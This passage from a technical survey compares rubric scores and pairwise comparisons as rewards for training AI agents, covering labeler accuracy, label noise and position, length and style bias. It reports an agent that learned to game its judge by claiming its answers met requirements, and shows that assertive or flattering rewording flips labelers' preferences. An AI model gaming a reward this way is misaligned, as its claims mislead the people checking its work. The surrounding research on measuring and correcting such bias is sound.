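The size of the advantage is less certain. The gap was 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, which both compare each answer with a reference answer, but less than 2 points on each of the other two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard may therefore have favored an agent trained to win comparisons. The labeler also graded the finished agents, as in most of the tests by Yang and colleagues.

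Shen and colleagues also tested existing methods with the same labeler. Six methods that used ordinary rubric scores averaged between 52.74 and 56.09, and four that used comparisons averaged between 57.82 and 61.79. With the better way of combining criteria, training on scores matched Tournament-GRPO, the weakest comparison method. The method that compared all pairs averaged 61.49, ahead of ArenaRL (58.62) and Tournament-GRPO (57.82). Yang and colleagues found the opposite order, so it is unclear whether tournaments have any advantage over comparing all pairs besides needing fewer comparisons.

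### Where rubric scores did better

Scores have beaten comparisons on tasks with requirements that a program can check. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a scoring system that first writes a rubric for the request and then judges each answer alone. An answer earns one point for each mandatory requirement it meets. Scores for general quality add less than one point in total, so they only decide between answers that meet the same number of mandatory requirements. The labeler can also run short programs, for example to count words.

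One set of experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of ReVeR and two labelers that compare answers using a rubric. Results are averaged over tests of instruction following and general chat.

| Reward | Average | Strict instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| Comparisons, Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparisons, Rubric-ARM | 51.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
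| Scores, ReVeR (first version) | 56.6 | 76.0 | 52.5 |
| Scores, ReVeR (second version) | 57.4 | 76.0 | 56.0 |

The agent trained with Rubric-ARM had by far the best result on Arena-Hard but became worse at following instructions. It had learned to praise its own work, and 56 of its 541 answers on the instruction-following test explicitly claimed to meet the requirements, compared with 1 before training. Such claims may influence a labeler that only reads the answer, but they do not affect a program that counts the words.

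In one example, the user asked for a reply that contained the letter p at least 15 times. One answer had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR's labeler counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six trials, while Rubric-ARM chose the wrong answer every time. A labeler that compares answers could run the same program, but Liu and Wang did not test one that did. The labelers also differed in size and training, so the results are better evidence for giving labelers tools than for scoring answers separately.

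Rubric scores can still bunch together, because many answers get the same total when each criterion gets only a yes or a no. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes or no with the probability the labeler gave to "true" minus the probability it gave to "false". On one set of answer pairs, this picked the better answer in 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random numbers. On another, it did so in 68 of 115 ties, compared with 67 for random numbers, so the probabilities were not always informative. Training with these scores raised an agent's average from 56.1 to 65.4, but the study did not train an agent on comparisons from the same labeler.

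*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for scores on theoretical grounds. If a labeler checks two answers against the same criteria, the results imply which answer is better, whereas a preference does not reveal which criteria either answer met. Scores do carry this extra information, but the preference they imply may still be wrong. In the test by Shen and colleagues, comparing the answers on each criterion produced a better agent than scoring them on each criterion.

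Comparisons can also provide almost no training signal if the opponent is too strong. *QUEST* (2026), which trains a research agent, first scored each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half of the resulting scores were close to 1. It then compared the agent's reports with those of a stronger model. The agent lost almost every time, so nearly all its rewards were 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same reward. Comparing an agent's attempts with one another avoids this problem because the opponents improve along with the agent.

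Pairwise preferences and numeric scores can also cover different parts of a task. *Open Rubric System* (2026) computes the reward by adding a rubric-based comparison with a reference answer and separate scores for requirements that a program can check. It uses comparisons for matters of judgment, where scores tend to bunch together, and scores where there is a definite right answer.

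## How often the labels are wrong

An agent can fail because its labels were wrong or because the training method made poor use of good labels, and success rates alone don't show which. In a simulator, researchers can check the labels directly against the true state, such as how far a drawer has moved. Several teams have done this for comparisons, and a few have done it for numeric scores.

### Errors on near-equal pairs

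Wang and colleagues checked the accuracy of the labels in their 2024 study of RL-VLM-F. They sorted pairs of images into ten bins by the true difference in progress, then counted the correct labels, wrong labels and "no difference" answers in each bin. As the difference grew, correct labels generally became more common, while wrong labels and "no difference" answers became rarer. The trend was clearest for the CartPole, drawer and soccer tasks, and correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. The study reported these results in a bar chart and did not give an overall error rate.

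Any noisy judgment produces this pattern, as the earlier calculation for noisy scores showed. The reference answer is also less meaningful for close pairs. A simulator will rank one drawer above another when their positions differ by a millimeter, even if no one could tell them apart in a picture.

The average error rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers sample. Suppose a labeler is wrong on 40% of near-equal pairs and 5% of clearly different ones. Its error rate is 29.5% if near-equal pairs make up 70% of the sample, and 15.5% if they make up 30%. Error rates from studies that sample different mixes of pairs are therefore hard to compare. A high error rate can also be fairly harmless if most of the errors are on near-equal pairs, since the two items in such a pair should get nearly identical rewards anyway.

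In their PLARE study, Luu and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of Gemini's preferences between short series of images were wrong. Their agents still learned most of the tasks.

### Open models since 2025

Two studies from 2026 measured how accurately open vision-language models label preferences. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL while agents trained on its labels. For each task, Müller and Kudenko, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, took 100 images from successful attempts and had models label every pair in both orders, which gave 10,000 labels. Their accuracy figures exclude "no difference" answers.

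| Labeler | Task | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CartPole | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | CartPole | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CartPole | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Soccer | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Soccer | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Soccer | 70.4% |
| Ovis2-16B | Pressing a button | 59.4% |
| Ovis2-16B | Opening a window | 54.7% |
| Ovis2-16B | Opening a door | 48.5% |
| Ovis2-16B | Opening a drawer | 47.7% |
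| Qwen3-VL-8B | Opening a microwave | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turning on a stove burner | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Flipping a light switch | 60.4% |

Larger models did much better on CartPole, where the labeler only has to compare the angles of two poles. Soccer requires a sense of depth, and the goal sometimes hides most of the ball, so even the largest model was wrong on almost 30% of pairs.

Ovis2 did no better than chance on the door and drawer tasks. It chose the second image in 81% to 94% of its answers, depending on the task, which limits accuracy when every pair appears in both orders. Also, when the object was in the same place in both images, Müller and Kudenko counted the image with the gripper closer to the object as better, so a labeler that judged only how far the drawer was open had no basis for choosing between them.

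These figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far larger. Agents trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's preferences, for example, learned to open the drawer.

### A test that came down to counting

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) checked labels in Darkroom, a game in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a point for every step it spends on a goal square. The labeler received the goal and a list of the squares visited in each of two attempts, and had to pick the better attempt. The instructions explained the scoring rule, so the labeler only had to count how often the goal appeared in each list.

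Four open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did poorly, mainly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1 labeled 100 of 100 random pairs correctly. In a sample response, ChatGPT wrote a short Python program that counted 68 visits to the goal in one attempt and 71 in the other, a difference that is easy to miss when reading.

A perfect result on 100 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The comparison changed both the model and its tools, so it doesn't show whether the small models would have succeeded if they could run code. In a task like this, a numeric score would be more useful than a preference, since the counts of 68 and 71 are the exact rewards.

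### Checks of numeric scores

Scores that are all off by the same amount still put every attempt in the right order, so checks of scores need more than one measure. *RoboReward* (2026) measured the average distance from the correct score, on a scale of 1 to 5, for videos of real robots. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.90. The error varied widely with the source of the videos, and GPT-5's was only 0.31 on one subset.

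Some of the errors are large. In an example from *TrustRoboReward*, a robot was told to put an onion in a big pot, but it left the onion on the table and placed an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1. Two versions of Qwen3-VL each gave it a 5, and two models trained specifically to score robot videos gave it a 4 and a 5.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores stay the same when only the wording of the goal changes. The researchers collected 2,390 robot trajectories and 21,673 rewordings, such as "After picking radish, place in pink bowl" for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl". Three language models removed rewordings that changed the meaning. The researchers counted how often the same trajectory got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

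When the rewording changed the description of the goal from an action to a result, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of trajectories with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently more stable. The two models trained to score robot videos did better, at 9% and 11%, but the team that trained these models also made the benchmark that supplied the videos.

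Jeung and colleagues also converted the scores into preferences between attempts that had made different amounts of true progress on the same task. General-purpose models ordered 61% to 76% of these pairs correctly, and the specialized models 82% and 86%. The models whose scores changed least with the wording also tended to order pairs best. But the researchers never asked a model to compare two attempts directly, so the results don't show whether direct comparisons would have been more accurate.

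Few audits test both comparisons and scores on the same robot behavior. *Large Reward Models* comes closest. It checked its fine-tuned labelers against simulator signals on attempts by two policies. The comparison labeler got the direction of progress right about 85% of the time for both policies. Progress scores put 80% of pairs in the right order for one policy and 93% for the other, while task-completion scores did so for only 45% and 64%. The tests may have used different kinds of pairs, but the results don't suggest that comparisons are always more accurate. Accuracy seems to depend more on what the score is meant to measure than on whether the labeler gives scores or comparisons.

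Another common check is the correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in a successful video. *TOPReward* (2026) used it on 497 attempts at 113 tasks. With the open model Molmo2-8B, an existing method that asks for written progress values gave a correlation near zero, while computing the reward from token probabilities gave a positive one. This supports the earlier evidence that written scores can leave out information the model has. A score that rises with time would also do well on this check, so the check can't show whether a model would detect a dropped cup.

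### What the labeler is shown

Some labels are wrong because the image leaves out information the labeler needs. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the last image of each attempt, with or without a line showing the path of the robot's gripper. For attempts that ended in nearly identical states, adding the line raised preference accuracy from 68% to 84%.

The reference labels in this test came from the reward for the whole attempt, which depends partly on how the robot got to the final state. The drawn path therefore let the labeler answer some questions that it couldn't answer from the last image alone. Singh and colleagues also report that success rates rose from below 50% to around 80%, but their full method also changed the reward model's loss, so the increase can't be attributed to the drawn path alone. Drawing the path requires the camera's position and settings,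 and it works less well when objects block the view or the camera angle is unusual.

The other obvious remedy is to show the labeler a video. *Robometer* receives video, and on pairs of attempts that differed in quality, its preferences were 27.0% more accurate than those of GPT-5-mini, which compared only the last frames. *Robometer* had also trained on robot data, so the extra frames may not account for the whole difference. *PRIMT* (2025) checked labels against those of human experts and found that vision-language models were more accurate when the two trajectories looked more different. It also uses a language model that reads a text description of each trajectory, on the theory that text is better for differences that unfold over time.

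A labeler in a simulator can use other data besides images. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of the robot and the objects along with the frames, and the model's progress scores agreed well with people's.

The evidence on hiding the robot and on camera angles is weaker. Wang and colleagues hid the robot in the Meta-World images but did not isolate the effect on accuracy. Hiding the robot also removes the gripper, so the labeler can't give credit for approaching the handle. Müller and Kudenko, who kept a fixed camera, point out that a two-dimensional image from one position may not contain enough information to match the simulator's labels. Katkuri and colleagues had trouble finding a workable camera position, which suggests that the angle matters but doesn't show how much.

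### Rewarding the change in a score

Some errors are unavoidable, so it helps if they do little damage. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, fit a model to pairwise preferences in the usual way, but reward the agent for the change in its output from one step to the next:

$$r_t=\hat s(x_t)-\hat s(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\hat s$ is the fitted model's output. The earlier outputs were 0, 1 and 2 for the shut, half-open and open drawers. Pulling the shut drawer halfway open therefore gives a reward of 1, leaving it there gives 0, and pushing it shut again gives −1, so the arm can no longer collect reward by holding the drawer half-open.

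Now suppose the labeler can't tell the half-open drawer from the open one, and its answers split evenly when the researchers repeat the question. As with a tie, training then pushes the two outputs together, so the agent gets no reward or penalty for opening the drawer the rest of the way. The more consistently the labeler picks the open drawer, the larger the reward for opening it. Inconsistent answers therefore weaken the reward rather than make it misleading. But if the labeler usually picks the half-open drawer by mistake, the agent gets a penalty for opening it fully.

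Lin and colleagues tested this on three simulated control tasks and three grid mazes, two of which had locked doors. The labeler read text descriptions of two consecutive states. In the mazes, where the correct answer was known, they used 1,000 pairs per maze to measure the accuracy of the labels and of the model fitted to them.

| Labeler | No locks: labels / fitted model | One lock | Two locks |
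|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% / 77% | 54% / 55% | 58% / 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% / 89% | 65% / 74% | 60% / 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% / 98% | 89% / 97% | 90% / 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

The fitted model was at least as accurate as its labels in every case, and often much more accurate. It has to give similar states similar outputs, so scattered labeling errors partly cancel out. Label accuracy can therefore understate the quality of the reward.

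With labels from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents learned fastest in the mazes when they were rewarded for the change. With the two weaker labelers, no method worked in the locked mazes when each pair got only one label. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, using the output directly worked better with the weaker labelers.

Müller and Kudenko use a related method, potential-based reward shaping, which comes with a stronger guarantee. They add the following term to a true reward that the agent gets for completing the task:

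$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ is the fitted model's output, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. If the potential is zero at the end of an attempt, these terms cancel over the whole attempt except for one that depends on the starting state. Bad labels can therefore slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best. Lin and colleagues' version has no such guarantee, but it doesn't need a true reward, which researchers often lack.

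Only 59.4% of Ovis2's labels were correct on the button task, but agents trained this way still learned it faster than agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the fitted model's output directly to the true reward, the output interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. They also replaced the language model with simulated labelers of fixed accuracy and ran 20 agents at each accuracy level. Learning sped up once accuracy reached 60%, and agents eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong.

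### Discarding, repeating and filtering labels

Discarding pairs that the labeler marks as equal helped on every task in the PLARE study, but this only works if the labeler uses that label when it is uncertain. Ovis2 output "no difference" at most 98 times in 10,000, even on the tasks where it did no better than chance.

Repeating each question takes more model calls but doesn't rely on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues simulated a labeler that was right 60% of the time in the maze with two locks. Agents earned no reward with one answer per pair and came close to the best possible result with ten. The simulated errors were independent, which is the most favorable case. With Mixtral as the labeler, asking five times and rewarding the change gave the best results on all four tasks tested. Using the extra calls to label new pairs instead would also average out independent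 errors.

A labeler's scores can change when the goal is reworded, so repeated scoring can use a different wording each time. Jeung and colleagues averaged the scores from five rewordings of each goal and found fewer contradictory scores and smaller errors for all five models they tried, though some contradictions remained. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B with a penalty for scores that varied with the wording, which cut the share of trajectories with contradictory scores from 20% to 6% on the hardest rewordings. The average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points, probably because the fine-tuning also used correct progress labels.

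Other methods leave the wrong labels in and change how the reward model learns. The robust loss that helped ERL-VLM with ratings made no clear difference when Müller and Kudenko applied it to pairs. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) drops the Bradley-Terry model. Its method, SARA, puts all preferred trajectories in one group and all rejected ones in another, then learns a summary of what the preferred group has in common. The agent's reward is the similarity of its behavior to that summary, so one mislabeled trajectory has little influence.

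SARA was tested on six simulated tasks, using preferences from existing datasets with some of the labels flipped at random. The table gives the average return over the six tasks, calculated from the published results, on a scale where about 100 is expert performance.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
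| Same, dropping the labels that fit worst | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

The ordinary reward model did no worse with 10% of the labels flipped at random, but it lost about 10 points at 20%, while SARA was still unaffected. However, none of these labels came from a language model, and random flips are easier to handle than errors that follow a pattern.

### Errors that follow a pattern

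Many filters for bad labels rely on neural networks' tendency to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorize exceptions. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model early in training is therefore probably wrong. RIME, a filter from 2024, removes suspicious labels and flips the most suspicious ones. The method in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) also flips the most suspicious labels, but sends some of the doubtful ones to a more reliable labeler.

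This approach works less well when the errors are systematic, because the reward model may learn them too. Li and colleagues tested RIME with several kinds of simulated error. The table shows the average return over five runs for HalfCheetah, a running robot.

| Where the errors fall | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| On similar trajectories | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
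| On pairs the reward model is unsure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| On pairs that combine the two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Errors on similar trajectories did only slightly more harm than random errors. Errors on pairs for which the reward model's prediction was uncertain did much more harm, probably because the filter had no firm prediction to check them against. The results varied a lot between runs and tasks, and on a walking task this second kind of error did no more harm than random errors at most error rates. Compared with three methods without a filter, RIME failed to come first in 94% of the settings for HalfCheetah, 63% for the walker and 56% for a four-legged robot.

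The language models mostly made errors on similar images, which should make the errors relatively harmless. On CartPole, 45.8% of the labels from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were wrong, yet the agent trained on them reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same share of random errors (closer to zero is better). The 32-billion-parameter model showed the reverse. It got 7% of its labels wrong, and its agent reached −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so the contrast could be due to chance. No agent solved the soccer task with either kind of error.

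## Tests for position, length and style bias

Random labeling errors partly cancel out when a reward model learns from many labels, but errors that always favor the same irrelevant feature remain, and an agent can earn more reward just by adding that feature. To find these errors, researchers change an irrelevant feature, such as length, while holding quality fixed, and count how many labels change. Almost all of these tests used text answers rather than robot behavior.

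### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues directly tested whether numeric scores or pairwise preferences are more vulnerable to bias. They used four open models as labelers, a small and a large one from each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families.

The first dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 requests. Each combines a question with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. For each request, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then restyled it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of them. For a question about Arctic weather, the assertive version called the region unforgiving, and the flattering version began by praising the question.

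The team instructed the labeler in both prompts to judge answers only by the formatting rules and to ignore length. For pairwise comparisons, the labeler chose A, B or a tie, and the team combined the model's probabilities from both orders of the answers. For numeric scoring, the labeler scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7.

The second dataset came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with answers from six older chatbots. No program can check these answers, so the team first recorded which of two answers each labeler preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then restyled the losing answer, with instructions not to change its content or correct its mistakes. A preference flipped if the labeler then chose the restyled answer.

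The table shows the percentage of MT-Bench preferences that flipped, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of ties between equally compliant IFEval answers. Each cell lists the result for numeric scores first, then the result for pairwise preferences.

| Labeler | Flips, assertive | Flips, wordy | Flips, flattering | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5 / 33.3 | 8.0 / 31.0 | 10.5 / 34.0 | 84.6 / 2.4 |
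| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0 / 42.5 | 12.0 / 39.0 | 7.5 / 32.0 | 93.2 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0 / 41.0 | 9.0 / 35.5 | 10.5 / 37.5 | 86.5 / 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 / 25.5 | 8.0 / 35.2 | 10.2 / 36.0 | 88.0 / 7.3 |

On average, about 35% of preferences flipped with pairs and 9% with scores. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

Not every flip is a mistake. Some of the MT-Bench answers may have been nearly equal, and o3-mini writes much better than a 2023 chatbot, so its version could be clearer even with the same content. The test didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many preferences flip without added style. However, the test used the same rewrites for scores and pairs, so these factors don't explain why pairs flipped almost four times as often.

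The flips also changed a ranking of chatbots. When the team rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots to sound more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise preferences and less in one based on numeric scores. An agent could learn to raise its reward in the same way during training. In Liu and Wang's experiments, for example, the agent trained on one set of comparisons learned to state that its answers met the requirements.

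*The Comparative Trap* (2025) also found that language models favor wordy and authoritative answers more when comparing answers directly than when evaluating each one separately. It proposes having the labeler analyze each answer on its own before comparing the two. This method reduced the bias on a benchmark designed to mislead labelers and outperformed separate scoring on MT-Bench. In RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt, by contrast, the labeler sees both images during the analysis.

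### How much a coarse scale hides

A scale with only seven values could lower the flip rate by itself. Suppose an assertive tone raises a labeler's impression of every answer by 0.3 points, and the labeler rounds to a whole number. If the original impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, two equal answers tie 70% of the time. A pairwise labeler with the same bias would pick the assertive answer every time. Because scores are whole numbers, an answer that trails by one point also has to gain two points to come out ahead.

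Tripathi and colleagues computed probability-weighted scores, which would almost never be exactly equal. The tie rates were 85% to 93%, so they must have rounded the scores or used the most likely score when counting ties. The IFEval answers also followed every rule, so most should already have scored at or near 7, where a confident tone can't raise the score much.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* how much the number of classes matters. They had 12 models score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts on two scales, and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. The table gives averages over the 12 models, calculated from the published results.

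| Outcome | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer scored higher | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Preferred answer scored lower | 13% | 21% |

The finer scale produced fewer ties and more reversed pairs for all 12 models. The answers were the same, so the coarser scale had hidden some of the disagreement. Similarly, when *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the labeler's instructions, merging classes on a five-point scale removed 58.6% of the apparent effect on judgments of coherence.

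But the coarse scale is probably not the whole explanation. In another IFEval test, Tripathi and colleagues compared an answer that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. The labeler had to rank the compliant answer higher to succeed, so a tie counted as a failure. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply lowered the accuracy of pairwise preferences, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, but barely changed the accuracy of scores. If the assertive tone had little effect on scores only because the scale was coarse, the scale should also have hidden many of the broken rules.

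A fairer test would give both formats the same chance to tie. Researchers could ask for scores from 0 to 100, or count pairwise answers with probabilities near 50% as ties, adjusting that range until the tie rates match. Until then, the 35% and 9% figures show that scores changed less often, but not how much the underlying bias differs.

### Swapping the order

To measure position bias, researchers show a labeler the same pair twice, once in each order, and check whether it picks the same item both times. They also need to repeat the question without changing the order, because some answers change by chance.

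A labeler can give the same answer on almost every repeat and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen3 8B had the highest repeat agreement of the 16 models tested, at 0.992, but was among the most position-biased. Asking the same question several times in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, which covers software development. GPT-4 picked the same winner in both answer orders for 82% of MT-Bench pairs and 83% of DevBench pairs. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 57% and 23%. Most of the stronger models gave the same judgment at least 95% of the time when a prompt was repeated unchanged, so chance explains little of the inconsistency between orders. The direction of the bias also varied, with GPT-4 leaning slightly toward the second answer on MT-Bench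 and toward the first on DevBench.

The bias is much smaller in some recent models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two older models with five from 2026 on 439 pairs of answers to questions ranging from coding to role play. The table shows how many answers per 100 changed. The last column subtracts the changes on a plain repeat and is calculated from unrounded figures.

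| Labeler | Plain repeat | Swapped order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

More than half of the changes in judgment by Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 also occur when the order stays the same. Without the repeats, both models would seem to have a sizable position bias.

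Other recent models are still strongly biased by the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 summary comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's answer depended on the order, compared with 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second summary in 87% of those 908 cases. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order produced inconsistent answers for 25% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama-3-8B.

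The bias can also return when developers adapt a model for labeling. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight were position-biased, with 8 to 24 extra changes per 100 answers. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B and had 8 and 14 extra changes, compared with 6 for the original. The study can't separate the effects of the additional training, the missing explanation and the way the answer is read out.

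The way a preference is read from a model's output can by itself distort measured position bias. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied the common shortcut of taking the preference from the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Three Qwen3 models began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and on those pairs the shortcut returned whichever answer came first. The shortcut moved measured position bias by as much as 42 points but changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions.

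### Why close pairs flip first

Suppose a labeler's reward gap between X and Y is $g$, and the first position adds $b$ to the log-odds of being picked. The log-odds of picking X are then $g+b$ if X comes first and $g-b$ if it comes second. The more likely answer changes with the order only if $|b| > |g|$, so the same bias can change it for every close pair without changing it for any clear one.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found this pattern with six small and mid-sized models that compared school texts by difficulty and student essays by quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in difficulty and 96% of the quarter furthest apart. When its answer changed with the order, it favored the first text in 97% of cases. On the essays, it favored the first text in only 3% of such cases, so a fixed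 correction for one task would have made results on the other worse.

They also checked how well each model's comparisons, taken together, reproduced the human ranking. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of the school-text pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rank correlations with the human ranking were almost the same (0.68 and 0.69). Across all models and both tasks, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the furthest pairs but only weakly with consistency on the closest pairs. Flips concentrated on close pairs can therefore do little harm, like labeling errors on near-equal pairs.

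Shuffling the order of the two items in each pair keeps position bias from consistently favoring one kind of item. If a robot study always placed the newer segment second, labels from a labeler that favored the second position would train the reward model to score newer behavior higher. With a random order, the bias favors each item half the time and acts like random label noise on close pairs.

### What to do with answers that change

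Suppose a labeler compares 100 pairs of drawer images in both orders, and its choice changes with the order for 30 pairs. Of the 70 stable choices, 63 are right. For each of the other 30 pairs, exactly one of the two answers is right, so asking about each pair once, in a random order, would give about 15 right answers. These figures are invented, like those in the table.

| Treatment | Right | Wrong | Ties |
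|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, in random order | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Ask twice, discard changed answers | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| Ask twice, call changed answers ties | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Ask twice, average the probabilities | 83 | 17 | 0 |

Discarding pairs whose preference changes when the order is swapped raises label accuracy from 78% to 90%, but it leaves fewer labels and removes mostly close pairs. The reward model then learns less about small differences, such as whether a drawer is half-open or slightly further out. Asking in both orders also doubles the number of calls to the labeler.

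If a labeler's answer changes when the two images are swapped, a common convention is to record a tie, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). In the Bradley-Terry loss, a tie pulls the two images' rewards together. This helps if the images are similar, but hurts if the labeler has a strong position bias and missed a clear difference. Averaging the 0 and 1 answers from the two orders has the same effect, since the average is 0.5.

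Averaging probabilities keeps more information. With a true reward gap of 0.4 and a position bias of 1.5, the labeler picks X with a probability of 0.87 when X is first and 0.25 when it is second. The average is 0.56, which still favors X, but the implied reward gap is only 0.24. Averaging the log-odds, 1.9 and −1.1, recovers 0.4 exactly. The last row of the table assumes that the averages favor the better response for 20 of the 30 changed pairs. Those 30 labels would mostly be close to 0.5, so the wrong ones would do less harm than confident errors.

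In practice, stable choices can be much less accurate than the 90% assumed here. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models compared answers to difficult questions. Their choices matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order did not change the choice, and on 47% to 51% of the other pairs. Swapping the order therefore identified pairs on which the models did about as well as chance, but it did not catch the 31% to 40% of stable choices that were wrong.

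The gain from correcting position bias also depends on how biased the labeler is. In *LCES* (2025), which grades essays by comparing them, 51% of Mistral-7B's answers on one dataset changed when the order of the essays changed. Correcting for this raised its agreement with human grades from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect agreement. The gain for GPT-4o on another dataset was 0.004, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the correction on both datasets.

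Numeric scores avoid bias from which item comes first, but they have their own order bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six models with rubrics that describe what each score means. The order of those descriptions affected the scores, as did the order of the criteria when a prompt had several. If the rubric stays the same, this bias may shift many scores in the same direction, which matters less when training uses only the differences between scores.

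### Longer lists and circular preferences

Position bias can also affect choices from lists. Shi and colleagues asked four models to pick the best of three answers, rotating the list so that each answer appeared once in every position. The table shows how often each model picked the same winner in all three orders.

| Labeler | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
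| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

Some of the decline is automatic, because three answers have to agree instead of two. If ties are ignored, random guesses would be consistent for 50% of pairs but only 11% of lists. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed to give a valid answer in 12% of cases with lists. The models only had to pick a winner, so the test doesn't show how reliably a model ranks the rest of the list, which Katkuri and colleagues required for robot images.

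Tripathi and colleagues found another problem with lists. They had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. When the replaced answer was last in the prompt, the order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When it was first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. The Plackett-Luce model doesn't allow for such an effect because it assumes that the relative chances of A and B don't depend on the other answers in the list. But without repeated rankings of the same list for comparison, some of the reversals could be chance.

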